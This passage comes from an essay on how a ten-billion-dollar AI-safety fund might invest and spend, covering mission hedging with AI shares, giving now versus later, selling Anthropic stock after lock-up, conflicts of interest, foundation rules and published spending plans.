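w could be above or below 1. If AI arrives soon, fewer other people will have time to make a discovery that a grant produces, so the grant makes more difference. But researchers take years to train, and money that arrives too late for the work to be finished achieves nothing. A boom that lifts AI shares will probably also make chips and researchers more expensive, so each dollar would buy less.

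If w is below 1, the fund should hold fewer AI shares than an index fund does, which is the opposite of hedging. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* treats both strategies as cases of Holden Karnofsky's rule of arranging to have "more money in worlds where money is relatively more valuable".

The example so far assumes that the fund's last dollar does as much good as its first. Suppose instead that each doubling of its budget adds the same amount of good, as the earlier allocation formula implies when spending is large. The fund would still buy AI shares only if w was above 4/3, but its best portfolio would now usually be a mixture. With w = 2, it would put 39% of its money in AI shares and end up with $16.3 billion if progress was fast and $10.9 billion if it was slow.

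### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens estimated the value of hedging with AI shares in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, using data that end in spring 2022. In his model, a donor has half their money in a concentrated holding, such as shares in one company, and half in a diversified portfolio. The donor sells a little of the concentrated holding, and the model calculates whether it does more good to put the proceeds into the diversified portfolio or into AI shares.

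Dickens used two versions of the diversified portfolio. One holds global shares and bonds. The other, a factor portfolio, is weighted towards cheap shares and shares that have recently risen, and includes some bets on falling prices. He expected the factor portfolio to earn more but included the simpler one for readers who doubt that. In the table, volatility is the typical size of a year's swing in value. The last column shows the expected return if the donor borrows enough at 2% interest to raise volatility to 30%. The figure for AI shares in that column comes from applying the same method to Dickens's inputs.

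| Investment | Expected return | Volatility | Return at 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated holding | 7% | 30% | 7% |
| Global stocks and bonds | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | 8% |

The model also needs a utility function, a rule for how much good money does in each situation. In Dickens's main version, an extra dollar does less good the richer the donor is, and more good in direct proportion to AI progress. He compares research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any one of the ideas might be the crucial one. With many years left, somebody else would probably have drawn the same idea later, but with half as much time, a draw made today is about twice as likely to make the difference.

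The volatility of AI progress is hard to measure, so Dickens used three substitutes and arrived at a range of 4% to 20%. Revenue across American industries gave 18% to 20%, scores on AI benchmarks gave about 15%, and forecasts of when general AI would arrive gave 4% to 9%.

Dickens then looked for assets that move with AI progress. A correlation of 1 means two things move together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. An industry's share returns had a correlation of only 0.21 with its revenue. The correlation with AI benchmark results was 0.17 for semiconductor shares and 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Using other measures of progress, the correlation for semiconductors was as high as 0.52, but the S&P 500 had a correlation of 0.50 with the same measure. Dickens used 0.2 as the correlation for a simple hedge and 0.5 as a rough upper limit.

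The next table shows how strong the correlation had to be for AI shares to beat the portfolio of global stocks and bonds.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation was enough |

AI shares did worse than the factor portfolio even on optimistic assumptions. They also did worse in every reasonable case under a second utility function, in which a donor's wealth grows until transformative AI arrives, so fast progress gives it less time to grow.

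Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not hedge with their next dollar, and 60% confident that they should not buy extra AI shares for any reason. He was 85% confident that any hedge with a correlation above 0.5 would reduce the donor's return. He put a 20% chance on having missed a critical consideration, and admitted that he had basically made up the utility functions.

His earlier model gives a formula for the ideal size of a hedge, as a fraction of the portfolio:

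ρ × σ_b / (γ × σ_h)

Here the hedge is a purchase of AI shares matched by a sale of the general market, ρ is its correlation with AI progress, σ_h is its volatility, σ_b is the volatility of AI progress, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to the donor. With ρ = 0.2, σ_b = 10%, σ_h = 20% and γ = 1.5, the fund would put about 7% of its money, or $670 million, into the hedge. Raising ρ to 0.5 and σ_b to 20% would increase the hedge to a third of the fund. But when Dickens removed general market movements from the industry data, the correlation between revenue and returns fell to 0.04, which would make the hedge less than 3% of the fund.

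The gain from hedging is also small. In *A preliminary model of mission correlated investing*, the best possible hedge raised expected utility by 0.01% to 0.3%. A donor could probably do more good by spending months on grants than on perfecting a hedge.

### Why borrowing decides the result

Dickens's diversified portfolio wins mainly because the donor can borrow to buy more of it. Global stocks and bonds swing by only 9% a year, so the donor can hold 3.3 times as much of them before reaching 30% volatility. The expected return is then

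3.33 × 5% − 2.33 × 2% = 12%

AI shares already swing by 25%, so the donor can hold only 1.2 times as much of them before reaching the leveraged portfolio's level of risk. At that level, their expected return is about 8%, and the hedge has to earn four percentage points more than that to match the leveraged portfolio's return. Even when AI advances unusually fast, the leveraged portfolio may leave the donor with more money.

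The extra value of money in a fast world is too small to make up the difference. Dickens compares a donor who mission hedges with a baker whose only cost is wheat and whose profit margin is 10%. A 5% rise in the price of wheat cuts the baker's profit nearly in half, so the baker has a strong reason to hedge. Under Dickens's main utility function, 5% faster AI progress makes a donor's money only about 5% more valuable. AI would have to be a third further along in the fast state than in the slow one to reach the 4/3 threshold in the two-state example.

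A $10 billion fund that followed this advice would borrow more than $23 billion and risk huge losses. Dickens estimates that a well-diversified portfolio with 30% volatility would have lost about 70% in the 2008 crisis and 85% in the Great Depression. A fund that had promised research groups three years of salaries couldn't accept losses that large, and few charity trustees would approve the loan.

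The case for hedging is much stronger if the fund can't borrow. Without borrowing, a mix of global stocks and bonds has an expected return of 5%, compared with 7% for AI shares and about 7% for global shares alone. AI shares are riskier, but Dickens thinks risk matters less to a donor than to someone saving for retirement. He concludes that donors who can't borrow should probably put their next dollar into the hedge. In the two-state example, if AI shares had the same average return as the diversified portfolio, the threshold would fall from 4/3 to 1.

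His earlier model seems to give the opposite result. Without borrowing, it usually puts nothing into the hedge. The results differ because the models define the hedge differently. In the earlier one, the hedge has an expected return of zero, and every dollar put into it comes out of a portfolio expected to earn 8%. In the ExxonMobil example, a tenth of the money is held in cash. A real investor could swap index shares for AI shares and stay fully invested, so the later result is the better guide for a fund that doesn't borrow.

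### What has changed since 2022

Dickens's benchmark data end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and his industry revenue data end in 2013. His estimates of the correlations required for hedging to be the better choice still depend on these data. Some changes since then favour hedging, but the largest weakens the case for it.

Donors can now buy shares in Anthropic, whose business depends almost entirely on its AI models. In 2022, by contrast, Dickens noted that AI was a small part of Google's business and hardly affected its share price. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the share prices of the companies most exposed to AI moved a lot around 29 releases of frontier models. This suggests that share prices are more strongly linked to AI progress than Dickens could measure, but reactions to releases don't establish a correlation over several years.

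Shares in a single company also move for reasons unrelated to AI progress, as Anthropic's did in their first two days of trading. *AI stocks could crash*, a 2024 forum post, points out that Nvidia's shares fell by 60% during 2022. ChatGPT was released that year, so a donor who held Nvidia as a hedge would have lost money while AI was advancing quickly. A basket of chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs would reduce the damage from one company's bad luck, but they can all fall at the same time.

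Faster AI progress isn't a reason to hedge if people expected it, because only surprises affect the decision in Dickens's model. In his benchmark data, average yearly improvement was 11% over 1985–2019 and 41% over 2015–2019, yet volatility was nearly the same in both periods. A new estimate would need to measure whether surprises have grown since 2022.

Borrowing also costs more than it did in spring 2022, when Dickens assumed 2%. If nothing else changed, global stocks and bonds would lose their advantage over AI shares at an interest rate of about 3.9%. But expected returns on stocks and bonds tend to rise with interest rates. If those returns rose as much as interest rates did, the diversified portfolio would keep its four-point lead. This updates only the model's comparison of returns.

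Dickens assumed that almost nobody was hedging against AI progress. The biggest change since then is that the largest new pools of charitable money consist of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI booms, the donors who hold these shares will be much richer and may already have paid for the best projects, so the fund's next dollar will do less good.

In the two-state example with w = 2 and diminishing returns, the best portfolio had 39% in AI shares. That percentage applies to all the money that will go to the cause, whoever owns it. If other donors hold $6.4 billion of AI shares for reducing existential risk, those shares already make up 39% of the combined $16.4 billion, and the fund should buy none. That $6.4 billion is only about 2.4% of the value of the Anthropic pledges and shares. The fund would have more reason to hedge if those donors sold their shares early or gave the money to other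 causes.

A fund that starts with Anthropic shares rather than cash has far more exposure to AI than is optimal in any of these models, and all of it is to one company. Dickens's most robust result, that a donor with a concentrated holding should diversify before considering a hedge, applies to such a fund.

### Betting that AI shares are too cheap

Many donors who say they are hedging believe that investors underestimate AI. Dickens calls buying shares for that reason ordinary profit-seeking. A hedge can be worthwhile even if AI shares are fairly priced, because it moves money into the situations where money does the most good. Profit-seeking requires the donor to be right about the price, but it makes sense even if a dollar is equally useful in every situation.

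The two-state example can include both reasons. Suppose the fund thinks that the chance of fast progress is p, while share prices still reflect a chance of one half. AI shares then win if

w × p / (1 − p) > 4/3

A donor who accepts the market's odds but thinks money is twice as valuable in the fast state gets 2 on the left-hand side. A donor who thinks money is equally valuable in both states but puts the chance of fast progress at two-thirds also gets 2. Both should buy the same shares, but for different reasons. If the market later agrees with the second donor and the price rises, that donor should sell, while the first still has a reason to hold. A third donor, who also puts the chance of fast progress at two-thirds but thinks money is half as valuable in the fast state, gets 1 and shouldn't buy.

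Small errors in judging whether AI shares are fairly priced matter more than the benefit of hedging. In one of Dickens's cases unfavourable to hedging, AI shares had to beat the market by only one percentage point a year to look better than global stocks and bonds, and by three to ten points to look better than the factor portfolio.

There is some evidence that investors ignored transformative AI in the past. *AGI and the EMH* argues that expectations of either explosive growth or extinction should raise interest rates, because people would have less reason to save. Real interest rates were low, so it concluded that investors firmly rejected the idea that such AI would arrive within ten years. Anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply or bet on AI.

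Two later studies of the bond market make this harder to interpret, and neither shows that AI shares are underpriced. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 major model releases by four frontier labs between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term American bond yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, especially after releases that forecasters saw as signs of faster progress. They think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, although *AGI and the EMH* predicted that yields would rise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also covers releases of models with published weights, and the total effect on yields across all its releases is hard to distinguish from zero.

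AI shares could be expensive for a donor because other investors want the same hedge. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models workers who buy AI shares as partial insurance against losing their income to AI. If there is a 1% chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that displaces them, they pay about twice as much for each dollar of dividends from AI companies as from other companies. Adding a 20% chance that such a leap causes extinction lowers this to 1.7 times as much, because the dividends are useless to them if they die. This is weak evidence, since Chen used AI agents to write everything after the preface and reports that they made some mathematical errors.

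*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* finds that shares with more exposure to AI have recently earned higher returns, which doesn't look like investors accepting poor returns in exchange for insurance. But it notes that some of the gain may have come from investors raising their expectations of AI companies' profits, and a gain of that kind is no particular reason to expect further gains.

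According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell some of their shares in April 2026, and so many chose to keep them that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. A later funding round valued the company at $965 billion, so their bet paid off. The post still calls that bet extremely risky, and one success doesn't show that the shares are underpriced now.

### When fast progress doesn't lift the shares

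AI shares might crash in some of the scenarios where the fund most needs money. An accident could lead governments to shut down large models, or competition could give the benefits of AI to customers instead of shareholders. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises this objection about donors in the effective altruism movement, whose wealth increasingly depends on AI going smoothly. It also gives the usual reply, that a crash would most likely mean the technology had disappointed and the danger was therefore less urgent.

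Even a modest chance of such a crash weakens the hedge. Suppose that in one in five of the fast worlds, AI shares fall to 0.6 times their starting value instead of doubling. Their average growth factor in fast worlds then drops from 2 to 1.72, and the threshold for w rises from 4/3 to 2.5. If money also does the most good in the worlds where the shares crash, the hedge is weaker still.

A donor could avoid this by paying a bank for a contract that pays out when AI advances, regardless of share prices. Dickens calls this an AI progress swap. It would track AI progress much more closely than shares do, but banks charge a lot for unusual contracts, and he found that a better correlation couldn't make up for even a modestly negative return. The bank could also fail before it pays.

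### Selling before the danger arrives

A hedge against extinction is useful only if the shares rise, the fund sells them, and the money produces some protection, all before the catastrophe. Dickens therefore thinks the argument for hedging works only with a slow takeoff, in which AI companies become visibly more capable and profitable for some time before their systems become uncontrollable. In a fast takeoff, the share price might jump only when it is too late to spend the money.

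The two-state example can also include the risk that money arrives too late. Suppose that a dollar does three times as much good in the fast state as in the slow one if it arrives in time, and no good if it doesn't. If q is the chance that it arrives in time, w is 3q, and AI shares are the better choice only if q is above 44%. In 2022 Dickens put 70% on a fast takeoff, while forecasters on Metaculus put 69% on a slow one, by one definition. If money arrives in time only in a slow takeoff, w is 0.9 on Dickens's figure and about 2.1 on theirs. The fund should then hold fewer AI shares than an index fund does if Dickens is right, and more if the forecasters are.

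Some uses of the money are much too slow. If the fund takes three months to sell its shares and six months to find projects, and the research takes two years, the results arrive almost three years after the share price rises. Shares in a lock-up would take even longer to sell. Grantmakers also couldn't handle the extra money. In the fast state, a fund fully invested in AI shares has $6 billion more than a diversified one. If each investigator granted money at the same rate as those on Coefficient Giving's technical team, granting the $6 billion in a year would take about 130 investigators, far more than the field has.

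The fund can spend faster on respirators and on rented chips for AI research agents, though factories need time to expand and people still have to check the agents' work. It could also sign options with suppliers in advance and keep a list of projects that it would expand within weeks. Without such preparations, it should treat w as below 4/3 and hold no more AI shares than an index fund does. If it makes them, and other donors hold few AI shares for the same purpose, a hedge of up to about 7% of the portfolio, spread across several companies, would be defensible. Borrowing wouldn't solve the problem either, because the fund would still have to sell a leveraged portfolio before it could spend the money.

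## When to sell shares and spend

Selling shares and spending the proceeds are separate decisions. The fund could sell Anthropic stock on the day a lock-up ends and keep the money in bonds for five years. How quickly to spend depends on how fast a dollar becomes less effective at reducing risk. The decision to sell depends on whether the fund would buy the same shares if it held cash, and on how owning them affects its judgement.

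### The rule for spending

A donor should wait only if the money will grow faster than the good done by each dollar shrinks. If a dollar next year does v times as much good as a dollar today, and r is the return on the money, waiting is better when

(1 + r) × v > 1

In an example with invented numbers, a commenter on an AI safety forum assumed that a dollar given to the donor's favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 given to it in a year. That makes v 0.59, and waiting does more good only if the return exceeds 70%. But the donor may find a better project during that year. The commenter therefore counted $1.40 that could go to any project as equal to $1.70 that had to go to today's favourite, which lowers the required return to 40%.

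Multiplying an average return by an average v can give the wrong answer, because both depend on how well AI companies do. Suppose the shares are equally likely to triple or to halve, an average return of 75%. If they triple, other donors get rich too and v is 0.4. If they halve, v is 0.9. Multiplying the averages suggests that waiting does 14% more good than giving now, but multiplying within each case and then averaging shows that it does 18% less.

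*The Donor's Dilemma* points out that the rule may never let a donor give. In its example, a donor earns 5% a year after inflation and so gives only if today's best option is at least 5% better than next year's. If that is never true, the money stays invested forever. With AI risk, the donor has to stop waiting at some point, because money can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

### Reasons to give early

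Before Anthropic's listing, some donation advisers urged staff at frontier labs to sell most of the shares they meant to give away. The advisers expected a lot of new money to arrive within one or two years, and they were largely right. AI safety funders were on course to more than triple their giving in 2026, though most of the Anthropic pledges are still locked up. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that the rest of the money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and argues that donors with cash should start the neglected projects that very large funders won't.

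Under the allocation formula, if a use has an absorptive capacity of $1 billion a year and other donors raise their spending on it from $1 billion to $3 billion, this crowding halves the good done by the next dollar. The fund would have to double its money in the meantime to make up for waiting.

Organisations also need time to grow. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes Timaeus, a research group that raised $599,700 in 2023 and later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. If Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of that grant, each early dollar led to $53 of later funding. But more funding doesn't necessarily mean less risk, and Timaeus was unusually successful. If a donor had backed 20 such groups equally and the other 19 had raised nothing, the return would have been about 38% a year, close to the 40% in the commenter's example.

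One reason to spend early on politics is that the fund's opponents may own the same shares. A boom that triples the fund's money would also enrich the technology investors who pay for campaigns against regulation. Another is that lobbyists need years to earn legislators' trust, and money may have less influence once voters start choosing candidates by their position on AI.

The weakest part of the advisers' case was the assumption that the field lacked money. One critic replied that the largest funders could already have spent ten times as much without running short of cash, and that caution and slow grantmaking had held them back. The fund would have to hire its own grantmakers to fix that, rather than give faster to the same few, which is another reason to start early.

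### Reasons to wait

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson make the boldest case for waiting to spend in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI. They think investors who prepare for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times, and that philanthropists should do most of their spending during that period. AI workers could by then replace scarce human staff, so donors could expand research on biological defence or on understanding AI systems almost as much as they wanted.

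Some of this is already happening. AI agents can now do safety research when a computer can score the results, but people still have to check the work. MacAskill himself worries that donors may learn to give well only through slow real-world experience, which more AI labour can't speed up.

Holding the shares has also been profitable so far. Anthropic's share price rose by about 41% between its private funding round in May 2026 and its listing six months later. Even if new share issues had diluted FTX's stake from roughly 8% to 3%, the stake would have been worth $45 billion at the listing price. FTX's administrators sold it for $1.3 billion in 2024.

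These gains are a poor guide to future ones. Michael Dickens wrote that other investors can also see the record of specialist AI funds, and that shares which do unusually well for three to five years have tended to lag afterwards. He was replying to a reader of his 2026 post who suggested expecting those funds to return 50% to 100% a year, given their record. Anthropic is also much larger now. A tenfold rise would value it at $15 trillion and a hundredfold rise at $150 trillion, more than all the world's listed companies were worth at the end of 2024.

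MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) argues for 30% to 50%. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI shares will also have grown tenfold and will pay out $1 trillion a year, so the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

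That example counts money for all causes. If only 1% of the $1 trillion went to existential risk, other donors would supply $10 billion and the patient donor would still supply half. New donors to the same cause reduce the value of waiting, but growth in existing donors' wealth only offsets the fund's own gains.

The two sides also have different goals. A commenter on the reply noted that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so he cares more about which of them we get than about whether we survive. A fund that exists to prevent extinction has much less reason to wait until the intelligence explosion begins than a donor with MacAskill's goal.

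### Three, ten or 25 years

The return the fund needs depends on the forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The next table assumes that the chance of arrival is the same every year and that any money left after arrival is worthless. It also assumes that each year of learning makes a dollar 5% more useful and, in the third column, that new donors make it 25% less useful. All these inputs are invented.

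| Median time to transformative AI | Chance of arrival within a year | Return needed while new donors arrive | Return needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 years | 7% | 36% | 2% |
| 25 years | 3% | 31% | Below zero |

Dickens generally assumes that investments return 5% a year after inflation. At that rate, the fund should not save its next dollar while new donors are arriving, whichever forecast it uses. After that period the forecast matters more, and with ten or 25 years to go, even an ordinary portfolio would justify waiting.

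The rule covers only the next dollar, and spending everything at once would waste money on weak projects. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) proposes giving an equal amount each year until AI arrives. That means giving 33% of the starting sum each year if AI is three years away, 10% if it is ten years away or 4% if it is 25 years away. A donor who can't choose between forecasts splits the money among them. With equal weight on all three, the fund would spend about $1.6 billion a year for three years, $470 million a year for the next seven and $130 million a year for the last 15. It would spend 47% of its money in the first three years, near the top of Manifund's range.

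Two older models estimate the best spending rate instead of assuming equal gifts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) never recommends more than 5% a year, while *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) recommends up to 35%.

| Median time to transformative AI | Equal yearly gifts | Dickens's 2021 model | Cook and Corlouer's model |
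|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 years | 10–13% | 5% | 25–35% |
| 18 years | 6% | – | 8–18% |
| 25–29 years | 3–4% | 3% | 5–15% |

The 2021 model's spending rates are low mainly because it assigns value to money left over after friendly AI arrives. One reader objected that leftover money hardly matters compared with whether humanity survives. An earlier draft of the model, which gave leftover money no value, produced much higher rates. The fund has no use for leftover money, so it should give little weight to the low rates.

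In the 2022 model, a funder buys research and influence over AI developers. Influence gets more expensive as competitors arrive, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, on which early progress adds little and progress in the middle adds a lot. A richer funder can reach the steep middle quickly, so it spends at a higher rate. Cook and Corlouer assumed the whole community had $4 billion for AI risk, so today's larger pledges would raise the best spending rate. They also found that if funders could recognise that AI was about a year away and spend 20% of their money in that time, their spending would do 56% more good than without a warning. The fund could keep about 20% of its money in assets it can sell within days.

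Forecasts also affect which projects the fund should choose. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* favours detailed plans based on existing techniques if time is short, and building up AI safety research in China if it is long. Some of the slower work takes years to produce results, so it can't wait until the forecast becomes clear.

### One company's shares

Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American stocks going back to 1926. Most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills, and the most common result was a total loss. About 4% of companies accounted for the whole market's net gain over those bills. Many companies in the sample were tiny when they failed, and Anthropic is much larger than the typical one. But large companies' shares can also fall a long way, and Meta's lost 64% in 2022.

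To justify holding only Anthropic stock, the fund would need to expect a much higher return than it would get from a diversified portfolio. If Anthropic's price typically moves by 60% a year and the portfolio's by 15%, the stock's expected return would have to be about 17 percentage points a year higher. This assumes that each doubling of the fund's budget adds the same amount of good.

Concentration is worse when other donors own the same shares. If Anthropic's share price collapsed, its founders, its staff and several existing funders would all have less to give, so research groups would lose their main donors and the likely replacements at the same time. A fund that had already sold its shares could keep the best groups running.

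The field has been through something like this. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's long-term future. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX couldn't pay them. Within days Bankman-Fried had lost almost all of his fortune, which Bloomberg had put at about $16 billion.

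The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many grants it had already promised. Some groups had hired people or turned down other offers because of those promises. Others had to give money back. The charity group Effective Ventures agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX that year. Coefficient Giving paused most new commitments in the same area while it assessed the effects of the loss.

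Bankman-Fried had used customers' money, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Ordinary diversification would not have protected grantees from the fraud. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* argued that the fraud was unusual but that the collapse of a young, unprofitable company was predictable, and that the effective altruism movement had relied too much on the money. The same commenter gave Anthropic only a 30% chance of listing by the end of 2028, so scepticism about paper wealth can also go too far. The fund can protect its grantees by holding the full amount of every promised grant in cash or short-term bonds. Groups that expect gifts of locked shares shouldn't hire staff until the money arrives.

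### Conflicts of interest

Suppose the fund holds $10 billion of Anthropic shares and considers a $75 million lobbying campaign. The campaign would add five percentage points to the chance of a law that would cut the share price by 10%. The fund's expected loss on its shares is $50 million, which brings the total cost of the campaign to $125 million. If only 1% of that $10 billion were in Anthropic, the expected loss would be $500,000.

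Even selfless managers would therefore have a reason to reject the campaign, and they would find it hard to tell whether that reason had distorted their view of the law. Putting the shares in a charity or a donor-advised fund stops the donor from profiting personally, but it doesn't remove the attraction of having more to give away.

Some people see an advantage in having the same conflict of interest as the people they want to persuade. An employee who owns Anthropic stock and supports a safety measure can tell colleagues that it would reduce everyone's wealth, including their own, and may persuade them more easily than an outsider could. That might work inside a company, but it won't reassure a legislator who wants to know who funded the campaign for a bill.

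Funders and grantees have handled financial ties to AI companies in several ways. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which ended their personal financial interest but left the nonprofit with the shares. Horizon, which places technology specialists in government offices, reportedly at one time refused donations from anyone who worked in the AI industry. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for testing their models, although it has used free access and computing credits. The last two policies protect the recipient's independence but leave it with fewer possible donors.

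Selling the AI shares is the cleanest way to remove the fund's conflict of interest. Until it sells, the fund could publish its holdings and let a committee whose members own no AI shares decide every grant that might affect a lab's profits. Forethought's podcast discusses a stronger step, an irrevocable transfer to an independent foundation with a written constitution. MacAskill and Davidson suggest this mainly to guard against value drift, the risk that donors who save for years stop caring about the cause. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* treats value drift and confiscation as losses that market returns don't show. If a donor has a 10% chance each year of abandoning the cause, a 70% return over one year is worth 53% in expectation.

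### Choosing a legal vehicle before selling

Putting money in a donor-advised fund can commit a donor to the wrong kind of recipient years before they make any grant. One commenter on an AI safety forum had put a sizeable share of their wealth into one, and a year later thought the best opportunities were outside 501(c)(3) charities. Another commenter suggested trading grants with a donor who still had unrestricted money. Such a trade needs a lawyer, because tax penalties can apply if a donor gets more than a trivial benefit from a grant.

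For Anthropic staff with a three-to-one match, political work would have to do at least four times as much good per dollar to be the better use of their money. One lab employee has made a binding pledge of half their equity because the match covers no more than that. Keeping the other half unrestricted would let them pay for lobbying. A donor can generally give appreciated shares to a 501(c)(4) organisation without owing tax on the gain.

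A private foundation must pay out about 5% of the average value of its investments each year, which would be about $500 million for this fund. It has until the end of the following year to distribute the money, and it owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. Reasonable running costs count toward the minimum, and so do most gifts to donor-advised funds, where the money may stay unspent for years. A foundation that earns 7% a year can meet the rule and keep growing, so spending only the minimum is much too slow for anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years.

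A foundation's required payout is based on its average assets in one year but due by the end of the next, which makes a concentrated holding riskier. If the fund's shares average $10 billion in 2027 and then halve in value, it still owes $500 million by the end of 2028, which is 10% of what it has left. A foundation also pays a 1.39% tax on investment gains, or up to $139 million on a $10 billion sale of founders' shares that cost almost nothing. Public charities and donor-advised funds don't pay that tax.

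### Selling after the lock-up

Most Anthropic employees face limits on when they can sell their shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they need a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Under American rules, they must wait at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires many employees to wait 60.

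Directors and senior officers must wait 90 to 120 days under the same rules. A founder in one of those posts who wants to sell in mid-May 2027 should therefore make a plan by mid-January. If the founders give their shares to the fund first, and anyone who manages its money has inside information, the fund will need its own plan.

A fund with $10 billion of Anthropic stock would own about 114 million shares at $87.64 each. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that up to 3 billion shares could become eligible for sale around the 180th day, so the fund's sale would be a small part of the supply. The price may fall as that date approaches, but probably not by much. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 earlier lock-ups and found that prices fell by an average of 1.5% around the day they ended. By comparison, a stock that moves 60% a year typically moves about 17% in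 a month.

The fund could sell $4 billion of shares as soon as it is allowed to, then a sixth of the rest in each of the next six months. If the price halved just after the first sale and stayed there, the fund would have $7 billion, compared with $5 billion if it had skipped that sale. If the price doubled instead, it would have $16 billion rather than $20 billion. Selling everything on the first day would end the fund's exposure to the share price sooner, but it would be more likely to push the price down, and trustees may find one irreversible decision harder to accept.

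The first $4 billion from the sales should cover promised grants and the reserve for a sudden change in AI progress. The rest should go into global shares and bonds. The plan shouldn't set a high minimum price, because if the stock fell below it, sales would stop and the fund would be left holding the shares it most needed to sell.

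## Dividing ten billion dollars: a worked example

Several writers have published plans for spending sums this large. They disagree about where the money should go mainly because they disagree about what is in short supply.

### What the published plans treat as scarce

An older answer on an AI safety forum describes how its author would spend $1 billion over ten years. The six uses include grants to existing groups, a new research organisation of about 50 people, and a reserve of $100 million to $200 million for computing power, which the author thought unimportant at the time but possibly vital later. An equal split would give each use about $16 million a year, and the author doubts that all of them could spend it. About 40% of the money might have to go to a large non-profit that trains ordinary mathematicians and programmers as safety researchers, and the author fears that bad ideas could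 spread there. This donor lacks the taste to tell useful projects from ones whose leaders are merely good at winning grants.

*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* says founders and researchers are scarce. Besides the uses covered earlier, its list includes American residence permits for about 100 foreign researchers, at $1 million each, and bounties for AI systems that report misbehaviour by themselves or other systems. The recurring uses that have a price could take $7.6 billion a year, of which $7 billion is salaries for lab researchers. Without those salaries, everything on the list with a price would cost about $6.3 billion over five years, so even this list wouldn't use up the fund.

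The Counterfactual starts from a shortage of political power, and would put billions into media and billions into political organisations. At the same time, it would fund more grantmakers, higher pay for researchers, and staff who help people find jobs after safety fellowships, so that the field could use the rest of the money. Anything left would go to prizes and an endowment. One commenter suggested starting more cautiously by asking a funder for $1 million to run trials for six months, then returning with a plan for $100 million.

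Pathways AI also describes founders as scarce, along with managers who can run a whole subfield. It proposes a venture studio, a firm that develops an idea for an organisation and then recruits people to start it. Sutter Hill, a successful studio, invested $3.1 billion in 2021, but in companies that could earn money from customers. Pathways AI would use the rest of a huge endowment for guarantees and loans. Some of these would do little to reduce existential risk, such as subsidised AI for tax offices in poorer countries. A futures market in computing power, meant to make a frontier lab less likely to go bankrupt, could even speed up the AI race.

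In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 in prizes in 2026 for essays on four questions, one of which asked what the OpenAI Foundation should do with its money. He received over 600 entries, according to *Blog prize winners*. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, won first place with a ten-year plan to end the spread of disease through the air. The other two winners, Ege Erdil and Michael Li, answered different questions.

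Pannu thinks the technology mostly exists but guaranteed buyers and political will are missing. She would spend $5 billion on research and trials, $15 billion on promises to buy germicidal lamps, $15–25 billion on installing them and $3–5 billion on building political support. These add up to $38–50 billion, a little less than her stated total of $40–60 billion. Governments would take over most of the spending once pilots in three rich countries had cut transmission by at least 40%. The research and trials alone would take half of a $10 billion fund, and the evidence for germicidal lamps is still weak. Pannu also sits on the board of Blueprint Biosecurity, whose director she would hire to run the research. The fund could still copy her practice of stating in advance which result would release the next payment.

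Nikhil Dominic, in *More Answers to the Dwarkesh AI Essay Competition*, thinks philanthropy can't replace a capable state and prefers a public wealth fund that owns part of the AI industry. Tyler John is more optimistic about private money in his guide for major donors, which Longterm Wiki summarises in *The Foundation Layer*. He argues that the problems have "mostly clear, tractable solutions" and that time, money and talent are scarce. He would fund alignment research, controls on dangerous capabilities, defences, work against concentrated power, and talent, and the grant fund he manages supports the same five areas. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists model audits and human oversight of advanced AI among its ways to prevent a seizure of power.

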